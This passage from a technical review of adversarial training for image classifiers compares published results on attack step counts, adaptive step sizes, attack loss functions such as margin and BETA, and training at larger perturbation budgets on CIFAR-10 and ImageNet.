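Because cross-entropy is a logarithm, an error of 10 means that the linear prediction can be wrong about the probability of the correct class by a factor of 22,000. An error of 0.1 corresponds to about 10%. The change between two steps and four is abrupt, and the networks with high curvature are the ones with no robustness. Single-step training can lose its robustness to PGD within about an epoch, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

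The link between curvature and robustness follows from an inequality that Qin and colleagues prove for every δ in the ball:

$$\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x)\big| \le \big|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\big| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

If both terms on the right are small, no allowed change can raise the loss much. The researchers therefore trained networks with these two terms as penalties instead of the usual loss on attacked images. Finding the point of greatest curvature still requires an inner search, but a short one is enough. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with two search steps and the curvature penalty alone kept 44.50% robust accuracy, while ordinary two-step adversarial training gave 0%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, their method reached 47.0% robust accuracy with two steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with thirty. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128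 processor cores. They tested on only 1,000 ImageNet images, but a gap of seven points is well outside the sampling error. These results are good evidence that short attacks fail because the loss is curved, since penalizing the curvature made two steps sufficient.

The two studies report different robust accuracies for two-step training, 0.0% in Qin and colleagues and 47.75% in Gowal and colleagues, and the later paper does not discuss the difference. Early stopping probably explains some of the DeepMind results. Gowal and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-40, which would preserve a network from before a collapse. Their one-step network has only 70.31% clean accuracy, about what a checkpoint from early in training would have. Their two-step network has 87.84%, so it seems to have trained almost to the end without collapsing. Differences in step size or learning-rate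 schedule may explain why the two-step results differ. *SORA* treats two-step PGD training as an upper benchmark for single-step methods, which also suggests that two steps can work.

The studies also differ at higher step counts. Going from four steps to sixteen gained 3.4 points for Gowal and colleagues and 0.23 points for Qin and colleagues. Four steps avoided collapse in both studies, but the benefit of more steps seems to depend on the rest of the set-up.

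### Step sizes that change during the attack

A fixed α has to suit every image at every stage of the attack. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, first replaced it with backtracking line search, a standard technique in numerical optimization. At each step the attack tries a large α and keeps halving it until the loss rises by enough:

$$L(x' + \alpha p) \ge L(x') + c\,\alpha\,\|p\|^2$$

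Here x′ is the current altered image, p is the gradient of the loss at x′, and c is 0.0001. The condition rejects steps that overshoot a peak. On MNIST, ten-step PGD training with line search gave 88.71% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.33% for training with a fixed step. Line-search training still did better under a stronger test attack that also used line search, with 88.00% compared with 86.09%. The choice of network mattered more. With a different small network, Xiong and Hsieh's ordinary PGD training reached 94.89% on MNIST under a ten-step attack.

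Line search is too slow for routine training because every candidate step requires another pass through the network. Xiong and Hsieh therefore trained a recurrent network with only 120 parameters to choose the steps. It works on one pixel value at a time. At each step it combines the gradient for that value with a memory of earlier gradients and outputs a movement of any size, whereas PGD would move by exactly α. They trained it alongside the classifier to raise the classifier's loss as far and as early as possible over ten steps.

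They compared this learned attack with PGD, both as part of standard adversarial training and within TRADES. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, under the most damaging of several test attacks and in the worst of five training runs:

| Classifier | Objective | Trained with PGD | Trained with the learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Standard | 40.8 | 42.9 |
| VGG-16 | TRADES | 45.9 | 47.2 |
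| Wide ResNet | Standard | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES | 52.7 | 54.1 |

The learned attack is stronger than PGD with the same number of steps. Ten learned steps reduced the accuracy of the VGG-16 from standard training to 41.07%, compared with 42.32% for ten PGD steps and 40.75% for a hundred. But training with the learned attack takes roughly twice as long per epoch, and every method in the comparison used ten steps, so PGD used less computation. In the DeepMind ablation, a comparable increase in computation improved PGD's result by only about half a point. The learned attack may therefore still be the better use of the time, but Xiong and Hsieh did not test their networks with AutoAttack.

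AutoAttack's APGD changes its step size according to a rule and uses momentum to keep its large early steps from oscillating. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the resulting attack as exploration followed by exploitation. These two phases suit a 100-step test attack better than a 10-step training attack, which has few steps to divide between them.

### Step sizes in single-step training

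With only one step, the attack's movement from its starting point depends entirely on the step size α. A larger step makes the attack stronger and, as long as training doesn't collapse, the network more robust, but it also makes collapse more likely. After a uniform random start, a single step of 10 levels moves 62.5% of pixel values to the edge of their interval, where clipping stops them. With a step of 14 levels, the share rises to 87.5%, so training covers little of the ball's interior.

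*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compared these two step sizes on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained normally with 10/255 but collapsed with 14/255. The loss first became distorted around the 10% of training images with the largest gradients. The paper's method, ATAS, therefore gives each image its own step size, smaller for images with large gradients. In a version with random starts, the average step was 10.8/255 and training did not collapse. The full method starts from the previous epoch's perturbation, as ATTA does, so images with small steps can still reach the edge of the budget over several epochs.

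*SORA* adapts the step to the curvature of the loss instead. It begins from the observation that a collapsed network has fitted one particular step length. After FGSM training at 8/255, a network can resist FGSM at the step length used in training and fail badly at 2/255. To avoid this, SORA varies the step length at random, up to a maximum that depends on how straight the loss is. Let g be the gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it, and let p be the sign of g. For a loss that is quadratic along p, the best step size is

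$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \frac{p^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

If the loss is linear, the gradient doesn't change, r equals 1, and the step can be up to 2ε, the method's limit. If the loss curves downwards, r falls and the step shrinks. With the published setting of α₀ = 0.02, a value of r = 0.5 gives a maximum step of about 10/255, and r = 0 gives about 5/255. This adds almost no computation, because the backward pass that updates the weights also produces g′. SORA applies the result to the next batch, assuming the network has barely changed.

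On CIFAR-10, the rule almost always chose the longest step, so a fixed step would have done nearly as well. The rule made a large difference on PathMNIST, a medical dataset of tissue images. SORA reached 35.54% accuracy there under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM, which performs well on CIFAR-10, reached 1.90%. In a separate test of SORA's parts, removing the adaptive maximum from training lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%. A step size that works on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on other data.

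### Skipping part of the computation

Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, keep all the steps but do less computation in each. They noticed that a network's internal activations change quickly in the first steps of an attack and very little afterwards, especially in adversarially trained networks. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, compares each layer's input with its input at the previous step and reuses the layer's previous output if the relative change is below a threshold ρ.

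Reusing an output breaks the chain of derivatives back to the pixels, so the gradient through that layer would be zero. Spiking-PGD avoids this by passing the gradient back through the layer's weights as if the layer had just computed its output. Without this correction, the attack is much weaker when it skips many layers.

ρ starts at 0.1 and falls to zero over 200 epochs, so the attack becomes more exact, much as some curricula add steps during training. Hou and colleagues tried several rates of decline on CIFAR-10. At the rate they preferred, ρ falls to about 0.027 by the halfway point. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, when the attack was skipping many layers, and then recovered. The best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of ordinary PGD training, with less than 30% of the computation.

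That percentage counts the layer operations that the attack carries out in full, not training time. The published algorithm reuses outputs in the forward pass but still computes a gradient for every layer in the backward pass, so the saving in training time is probably less than 70%. Attacks that stop once the label flips instead save time by skipping whole steps.

### Steps in recent practice

Hou and colleagues describe ten-step PGD as the standard procedure for adversarial training, and researchers sometimes use it on large images too. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 for ten epochs with ten steps and a budget of 0.03, slightly under 8/255. But *Generalist++* (2025) cut the attack from ten steps to three for its ImageNet experiments to save computation.

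Short attacks are easier to justify on ImageNet when the budget is 4/255, as it was in those experiments, because the allowed interval is only eight levels wide and the loss is usually closer to linear across a smaller ball. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that weak data augmentation, meaning milder random changes to the training images, also made short attacks more effective throughout training. Its best ImageNet network reached 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack.

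Larger models make it harder to use many steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adversarially trained a vision-language model with a 20-billion-parameter language component, using two steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel by at most four levels. In the run with a budget of 12 levels, the allowed interval was 24 levels wide, so the attack could cross only a sixth of it.

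## Which loss the training attack should maximize

The choice of loss affects which altered images an attack finds, while the number and size of its steps affect how well it maximizes that loss. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy for both the attack and training. Danskin's theorem assumes that the two losses match, but it applies only loosely to real attacks. Moreover, an attacker's goal is a wrong label, which a high cross-entropy does not guarantee. Another loss might be easier to maximize or lead more directly to misclassified images.

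### What each loss pushes towards

The main alternatives to cross-entropy are the KL divergence and the margin loss. TRADES uses the KL divergence, which compares the network's predictions on the original and perturbed images. This loss ignores the label, so if the network already misclassifies the original image, the attack may push the prediction towards the correct class. The margin loss, also called the CW loss, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit.

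Rearranging the gradient of the cross-entropy makes it easy to compare with that of the margin loss:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (1-p_y)\Big(\sum_{i\neq y} q_i\,\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}$$

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{Margin} = \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y, \qquad j = \text{the leading wrong class}$$

Both losses push the correct class's score down. Cross-entropy also pushes up a weighted average of all the wrong classes' scores, while the margin loss pushes up only the highest-scoring wrong class. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.4 and three wrong classes have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Cross-entropy gives the wrong classes weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The margin loss gives the first a weight of 1 and the others 0, unless one of them overtakes it.

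### Six combinations of attack and training loss

Gowal and colleagues combined these three attack losses with two training losses, ordinary cross-entropy on the attacked image and the TRADES loss. They tested each WRN-28-10 with 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss, and then with the stronger suite from their step-count experiments. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, and the last column is for training with 500,000 extra images:

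| Training loss | Attack loss | Clean | Margin PGD-40 | Stronger suite | Drop | Stronger suite, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 | 58.41 |
| Cross-entropy | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 | 56.89 |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 | 58.98 |
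| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 | 57.82 |

Without the extra data, training with the margin attack produced the best of the six networks under margin PGD but the second worst under the stronger suite. With the extra data, it produced the best network under margin PGD, at 61.53%, and the worst under the stronger suite, at 55.18%. Under the stronger suite, it trailed cross-entropy by two points without the extra data and three with it, far more than the run-to-run spread of about a quarter of a point.

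Gowal and colleagues attribute the drop to gradient masking. The weaker test used the same loss as the training attack, so it tended to miss the same errors. A likely reason is that the margin attack targets only the leading wrong class. Suppose "dog" is the leading wrong class for a picture of a cat, but no allowed change lifts its score above that of "cat". "Deer" starts further behind but could overtake "cat" somewhere else in the ball. The margin attack keeps targeting "dog", so it never finds the "deer" error during training. MultiTargeted, part of the stronger suite, targets each wrong class in turn and can find it. Cross-entropy always gives "deer" some weight, so training with it is less likely to leave that error in place.

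The choice of checkpoint may have made the problem worse, because Gowal and colleagues used a PGD-40 test for early stopping, and a network that masks its gradients does well on that test.

The KL attack with ordinary training gave the highest clean accuracy but low robust accuracy, which suggests that the attack produces milder training examples. Within TRADES, it is unclear whether KL or cross-entropy is better, because cross-entropy was 0.85 points ahead on CIFAR-10 alone but 0.47 points behind with the extra data.

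### The argument for a margin attack

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy is the wrong loss for the attack. In the standard objective, the attack maximizes the same loss that training minimizes, which makes it a zero-sum game. Cross-entropy suits training because it is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, whenever the network misclassifies an image, since the correct class then has a probability of at most one half. If training pushes the loss on an image below that level, the network classifies it correctly.

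The attack needs a high loss to guarantee an error, but cross-entropy does this only at very high values. With ten classes, the correct class can have the highest probability at barely above 0.1, where the cross-entropy is about 2.30. Between 0.69 and 2.30, the loss alone does not determine whether the predicted label is right. The upper limit of this range rises to 6.9 with a thousand classes, and the range disappears with two.

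Robey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes, whose scores are

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2,\; -x_1,\; x_1)$$

The original point is (0, −1), and its correct class is class 1. The attack may move the point in any direction by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.8.

| Perturbation | New point | Scores | Cross-entropy | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
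| None | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| (0, 0.8) | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| (0.566, 0.566) | (0.566, −0.434) | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 | 0.92 | 3 |

Cross-entropy is highest at (0, 0.8), where the classifier is still correct. The diagonal perturbation causes a misclassification but gives a lower cross-entropy. Moving to the right raises the class 3 score and lowers the class 2 score by the same amount, so the two effects cancel in the weighted average at the start.

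To check that (0, 0.8) is the true maximum, write the perturbation as (η₁, η₂). The best η₂ for a given η₁ uses up the rest of the budget, so maximizing the cross-entropy means maximizing

$$\ln(2\cosh \eta_1) + \sqrt{0.8^2 - \eta_1^2}$$

For positive η₁, the derivative tanh η₁ − η₁/√(0.8² − η₁²) is negative, because tanh η₁ is smaller than η₁ and the square root is smaller than 1. By symmetry, the cross-entropy loss is therefore largest at η₁ = 0. The margin of class 3 over class 1, η₁ + η₂ − 1, is instead largest on the diagonal, where it reaches 0.8√2 − 1 = 0.13. The same calculation shows that maximizing cross-entropy fails to find an error at every radius between 0.71, where the first errors appear, and 1. More steps would not help, since the attack has already reached the maximum of its loss.

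The problem seems to affect few images on real networks. In Croce and Hein's tests on the published TRADES network, attacking class by class fooled the network on about two more images per hundred than attacking the cross-entropy did.

### BETA

Robey and colleagues turned the argument into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack". For each training image it works as follows:

1. Choose a separate random start for every wrong class.
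2. For each wrong class j, take several gradient steps to raise z_j − z_y, returning to the budget after each one.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin and discard the rest.

The network then trains on the resulting image with ordinary cross-entropy. The attack and the training optimize different functions, so the game is no longer zero-sum. If the attack could find the exact maximum for every class, it would find a misclassified version of the image whenever one existed. It can't find the exact maximum in a neural network, so this guarantee does not hold in practice.

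On CIFAR-10, ten-step BETA takes 91 gradient computations per image at each update (nine ten-step searches plus one computation for the weights), whereas PGD-10 takes 11. On ImageNet, BETA would need 999 searches per image. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, acknowledges that discarding all but one perturbation may waste computation. The earlier paper derives a smoothed version that trains on all the perturbations, weighted by margin, but its CIFAR-10 results are for the version that keeps one.

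Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested the best and last checkpoints. The number after each method is its number of attack steps, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean, best | PGD-40, best | PGD-40, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES-10 | 81.64 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
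| BETA-5 | 87.02 | 43.94 | 42.56 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-10 | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-20 | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, BETA-10 and PGD-10 are equally robust under APGD, though BETA-10 has 1.7 points more clean accuracy. BETA's advantage in robustness appears later in training. Between the best and last checkpoints, PGD-10 training loses 6.5 points of accuracy under PGD-40, while BETA-10 loses 0.2. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong loss in the attack.

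The results don't fully support that conclusion. Under APGD, PGD-10 training loses only 1.7 points. Its last checkpoint also scores higher under APGD than under PGD-40, which is odd because APGD is the stronger attack, and this casts some doubt on the measurements. The baseline is weak, since Rice and colleagues got about 53% from a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD training and early stopping. BETA also runs nine searches per image, so its loss is not the only difference from PGD. PGD on the cross-entropy with nine restarts would have been a fairer comparison. Robey and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the networks they trained.

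BETA has stronger support as a test attack. On nine leading models from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack and ran about five times as fast. AutoAttack's targeted APGD, also limited to 30 steps, did as well or very slightly better on every model, so BETA's strength probably comes from attacking class by class.

### Whether the two results conflict

Both papers trained on margin attacks, and in principle the attacks have the same target. Gowal and colleagues took the highest margin over the wrong classes at each step, while BETA maximizes each margin separately and takes the highest at the end. The order makes no difference to the exact maximum:

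$$\max_{\delta}\,\max_{j\neq y}\,(z_j - z_y) \;=\; \max_{j\neq y}\,\max_{\delta}\,(z_j - z_y)$$

The attacks therefore differ only in how they search. Gowal and colleagues' single search produced masking and a less robust network than cross-entropy did. This is evidence against the view that a correct objective is enough, but not against BETA, whose nine searches should catch errors that a single search misses. BETA-10 shows little sign of masking, since its accuracy drops by less than a point when the evaluation attack changes from PGD-40 to APGD, although BETA-20's drops by almost four.

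The studies can't be compared on robust overfitting because Gowal and colleagues reported only early-stopped checkpoints. For a network stopped early, neither study gives a good reason to replace cross-entropy with the margin loss. BETA-10 matched PGD-10 under APGD but used eight times the computation, and BETA-20 gained 0.9 points with sixteen times the computation.

### Attacking the features of a whole batch

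In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) removed the label from the attack. They wanted to avoid label leaking, in which the perturbation reveals the correct class, and to stop the attack from pushing every image towards the nearest decision boundary.

Their attack alters a batch of images together. It compares the network's outputs just before the softmax, which the paper calls features, for the original images x_i and the altered images x′_j:

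$$D = \min_{T} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\big(1 - \cos(f(x_i),\, f(x'_j))\big)$$

T_ij is the share of original image i that the method matches to altered image j, and every image has the same total share. The method chooses the matching that minimizes the total feature distance between matched images, weighted by T_ij. This minimum, D, is known as an optimal transport distance. The attack takes one step of size ε from a random start to raise D. An altered image adds little to D if it resembles another image in the batch, so the attack has to spread the features out as a group.

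With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang reported 90.0% clean accuracy and 70.5% under PGD-20. Their version of Mądry's method scored 85.7% and 44.9%. A gain of 25 points from a one-step attack would have been remarkable, but the paper's own results contain several warning signs:

- Replacing cross-entropy with the CW loss in a 20-step test cut accuracy from 70.5% to 62.4%, and 100 steps cut it to 60.6%. The Mądry network scored about 45% on all of these tests.
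- On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 cut accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%.
- A network that Zhang and Wang trained on random perturbations, with the other settings unchanged, scored 29.9% under PGD-20 and 18.3% under PGD-100.

Random noise normally gives almost no protection against PGD, so the last result suggests that some shared setting was weakening the test attack. One candidate is the heavy label smoothing, which spreads half of each label's weight over the classes. Gowal and colleagues later listed feature scattering among the defences that stronger attacks had broken.

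### Sampling perturbations

The methods so far keep one damaging perturbation per image. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, instead treat the perturbed image x′ as a random draw from a distribution that favours high loss and small changes:

$$p_{\text{adv}}(x') \;\propto\; \exp\big(c_2\,\mathrm{CE}(x', y) - c_1\|x'-x\|_2^2\big)$$

The distance penalty replaces the fixed budget. To draw an image, the method starts from uniform noise and takes 100 steps of Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient steps with random noise. With the published step size of 0.3, exact sampling would need noise with a standard deviation of √0.6, or about 0.77, at each step, but the method uses a standard deviation of 0.001. It therefore settles near a peak of the distribution and in practice is closer to maximization with a distance penalty than to sampling.

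The method, PAT, is designed to improve *probabilistic robustness*, the share of random perturbations that leave the label correct. This differs greatly from robust accuracy. If one perturbation in 10,000 flips the label, an image is 99.99% probabilistically robust, yet an attacker who finds that perturbation succeeds every time. Robey measured both on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, counting an image as probabilistically robust if at least 95% of random perturbations left it correct. Ordinary training scored 84.20% on probabilistic robustness and 1.25% on accuracy under PGD. PGD training scored 82.90% and 47.07%, and a method designed for probabilistic robustness scored 90.63% and 0.71%.

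PAT's theory is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{PR} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_{\text{dis}}}\big[c_2\,\mathrm{CE}(X,y)\big]}{\gamma_*}$$

Here p_dis is random noise around the original image, and γ* is the lowest value of c₂·CE at any misclassified point. If the average loss on noisy images is small, c₂·CE can reach γ* on only a small share of them. Raising the bound therefore means lowering that average, which needs no attack. PAT draws adversarial images and gives each an importance weight proportional to exp(−c₂·CE), which cancels the bias toward high loss. With enough draws per image, the weighted gradient equals the gradient on plain noise.

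In practice, PAT draws one perturbation per image and compares weights across the batch. Weights with c₂ = 0.42 would concentrate training on the easiest images, so PAT uses β = 0.001 instead. An image with a loss of 5 then gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0, so training is almost unweighted.

The paper nevertheless reports that the weights have a large effect. On CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, removing them lowered probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale from 67.12% to 63.98%. With a ResNet-18, the score was 59.78% with the weights and 59.83% without them. Such small differences in weight are unlikely to have caused the three-point drop on the Wide ResNet, and the paper gives no spread across runs, so the drop may be due to chance.

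These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness at noise scales of 0.1 and 0.2, several times larger than 8/255, which is 0.03:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | CW-20 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 82.00 | 45.80 | 44.94 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| MART | 78.56 | 51.30 | 47.02 | 94.26 | 78.29 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 30.51 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

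PAT scores 0.3 points higher than PGD training at the smaller noise scale and 3.6 points higher at the larger one, but 13 points lower under PGD-20. With a Wide ResNet, MART comes within 0.3 points of PAT at the larger noise scale and scores 15 points higher under PGD-20. PAT also needs 100 attack steps per update instead of ten.

Langevin steps need not weaken worst-case robustness. DALE, another method in Robey's thesis, also uses them to produce its training perturbations. It scored 50.02% under PGD, three points higher than PGD training in the same comparison.

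## The size of the perturbation budget and raising it during training

The budget ε sets the size of the region the attack can search, and the attack's loss affects which altered images it finds there. Most researchers train and test at the same ε. Others train at a larger ε than they test at, or start with a small ε and raise it during training. This section covers methods that use one budget for all images, although some methods give each image its own.

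### Why the training budget can differ from the test budget

The ball of radius 10/255 around an image contains the ball of radius 8/255, so a network that classifies every point of the larger ball correctly is also robust at 8/255. If training worked perfectly, the larger budget would be unnecessary, because training at 8/255 would already give full robustness at that radius.

In practice the training attack misses some perturbations that cause errors, and networks are less robust on new images than on training images. Suppose training at 8/255 leaves the decision boundary 9/255 from a training image. The boundary may be only 7/255 from a similar test image. Training at a slightly larger ε can move the boundary far enough away to protect both images against perturbations of 8/255. This probably lowers clean accuracy, because the network has to hold its prediction constant over a larger region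 and can make less use of faint details that help it classify unaltered images.

Gowal and colleagues raised the training budget by 10% and 20% and still tested at 8/255, with the same WRN-28-10 and strong attacks as in their other experiments. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Training ε | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
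| Standard | 8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| Standard | 8.8/255 | 82.13 | 51.65 | 90.16 | 58.72 |
| Standard | 9.6/255 | 83.60 | 51.81 | 89.39 | 58.77 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, the larger budgets of 8.8/255 and 9.6/255 add 0.85 and 1.01 points of robust accuracy. Both gains are well above the run-to-run spread of 0.23 points, so they are probably real, but the 0.16-point difference between them is within that spread. With the extra data, the gains shrink to 0.31 and 0.36 points against a spread of 0.25, and clean accuracy falls by 1.5 points. The larger budgets are then worth using only if robustness matters far more than clean accuracy.

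Gowal and colleagues saw no similar improvement when they raised the budget for TRADES, though they did not publish those figures. They suggest that TRADES already controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy through its coefficient β. On CIFAR-10 alone, standard training at 9.6/255 comes within 0.1 points of TRADES at 8/255, so much of TRADES's one-point lead there may reflect a different balance between the two accuracies. With the extra data, TRADES still leads by 0.7 points.

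A larger budget can also help single-step training. *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) confines weight updates to a small subspace to prevent catastrophic overfitting. With this method, a larger training radius improved PGD-20 accuracy at several test radii, but only within a certain range.

### What happens at 16/255

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets up to 16/255. Besides AutoAttack they used GAMA, a strong 100-step gradient attack. AWP, the best of their baselines, is TRADES with an extra step that shifts the weights to raise the loss before each update, so that training favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights. Accuracies are in per cent:

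| Training | Training ε | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 10/255 | 79.38 | 48.68 | 18.18 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47 | 49.87 | 19.66 |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63 | 40.55 | 15.92 |

Raising the PGD training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 improves robust accuracy by only 0.1 points at the usual test budget, so the one-point gain on the WRN-28-10 may not carry over to other networks. Doubling the training budget to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and also lowers robust accuracy at 8/255, but it improves robust accuracy at 16/255. With TRADES and AWP, networks trained at 16/255 are less robust than those trained at 8/255, even when tested at 16/255.

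The KL attack may be part of the reason. Addepalli and colleagues also trained an AWP variant at a fixed 16/255 with a cross-entropy attack, which reached 25.91% under GAMA at that budget. The variant also differed from AWP in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Why large budgets are hard to train on

One problem is underfitting, in which the loss stays high even on the training images. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, prove that for a linear classifier and a large enough ε, the best solution is to ignore the image and give every class the same score. The case of two equally common classes is easy to work out. Let y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier use the sign of w·x. The worst-case loss for one image is then exactly

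$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\big) = \ln\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Larger weights separate the classes better but also give the attack more leverage. Let m be half the largest difference, at any single pixel, between the average images of the two classes. Because the loss is convex, its average over the data is at least

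$$\ln\big(1+e^{(\varepsilon-m)\|w\|_1}\big)$$

Once ε reaches m, no choice of weights gives a loss below ln 2, which is the loss when every weight is zero.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar difficulty early in the training of deep networks, which are not linear. During the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger budgets produced smaller gradients, the weights stayed closer to their initial values, and the training error fell more slowly. In narrow networks, whole layers can stop responding to the input. The network then predicts the same class for everything, as Mądry and colleagues found with their smallest networks.

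Late in training, large budgets have the opposite effect on the gradients, which stay large instead of dying away. The altered image depends on the weights, so a tiny change in the weights can make the attack switch to a quite different image, and the gradient then jumps. For two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂, Liu and colleagues derive the bound

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le C_1\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon\, C_2$$

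Here L_ε is the loss on attacked images, and C₁ and C₂ measure how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the pixels, respectively. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second remains and grows with ε.

Adversarial training from random weights can fail at a large perturbation budget even when a good solution exists. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that the training loss barely fell at large budgets, whatever architecture, optimizer or learning rate they tried. They then took a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained at 8/255 and trained it for five more epochs at 16/255. Under a 200-step PGD attack at 16/255, its accuracy was 32%, compared with 18% for a network trained only at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 75% compared with 87%. Starting from the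 weights of an ordinary classifier did not help.

Addepalli and colleagues succeeded in training from scratch at 16/255, so the failure depends on the set-up. In their comparison at 16/255, the two-stage method had higher clean accuracy than direct PGD training (72.04% versus 64.93%) but lower accuracy under GAMA (23.01% versus 26.73%).

### When the altered image no longer matches its label

A large budget also lets the attack change what a person sees. At 8/255, an altered CIFAR-10 image looks the same as the original. At 32/255, the attack can often turn it into a picture of something else. The effect at 16/255 is in between, and Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after such an attack. Standard training still labels this image "frog", which conflicts with what the network learns from real deer.

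The risk that an attack changes an image's apparent class depends on the image and the network. Low-contrast images change apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly add what looks like noise, while attacks on a robust network tend to add recognizable features of another class. The risk therefore grows as adversarial training makes the network more robust.

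The effect resembles training on wrong labels. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) links larger perturbation radii to more of this label noise and to robust overfitting. Its guarantee that an overfitted network can still be robust applies only if the radius is less than a third of the training set's separation distance, which measures how close together the training images are.

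On MNIST, no classifier can do better than guessing at ε = 0.5 (on a 0–1 scale), because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. Shaeiri and colleagues nevertheless found that networks appeared to learn at such budgets. The training attack must have failed to find the grey image, so the low training loss was not evidence of robustness.

### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

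Addepalli and colleagues designed a method, OA-AT, for training at 16/255 without forcing the original label onto every altered image. The "oracle" is a person looking at the image. OA-AT builds on AWP and works as follows:

1. For the first quarter of training, ε stays at 4/255. It then rises linearly and reaches 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Until ε reaches 12/255, the network trains on ordinary cross-entropy attacks.
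3. From then on, half the batches use an attack that is free to change the image's appearance. The network's target on these images is a mixture of its prediction on the original image and its prediction on a strongly altered one. The weight on the original falls from 1 to 0.8.
4. The other half use an attack that has to raise the loss while keeping the image similar to the original. Its objective is the cross-entropy minus a multiple of LPIPS, a distance between a network's internal features for the two images. Here the target is the prediction on the original image alone.

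LPIPS usually relies on an ordinary network, but that version did not separate the two kinds of change. OA-AT instead uses an averaged copy of the network being trained, which adds almost no computation.

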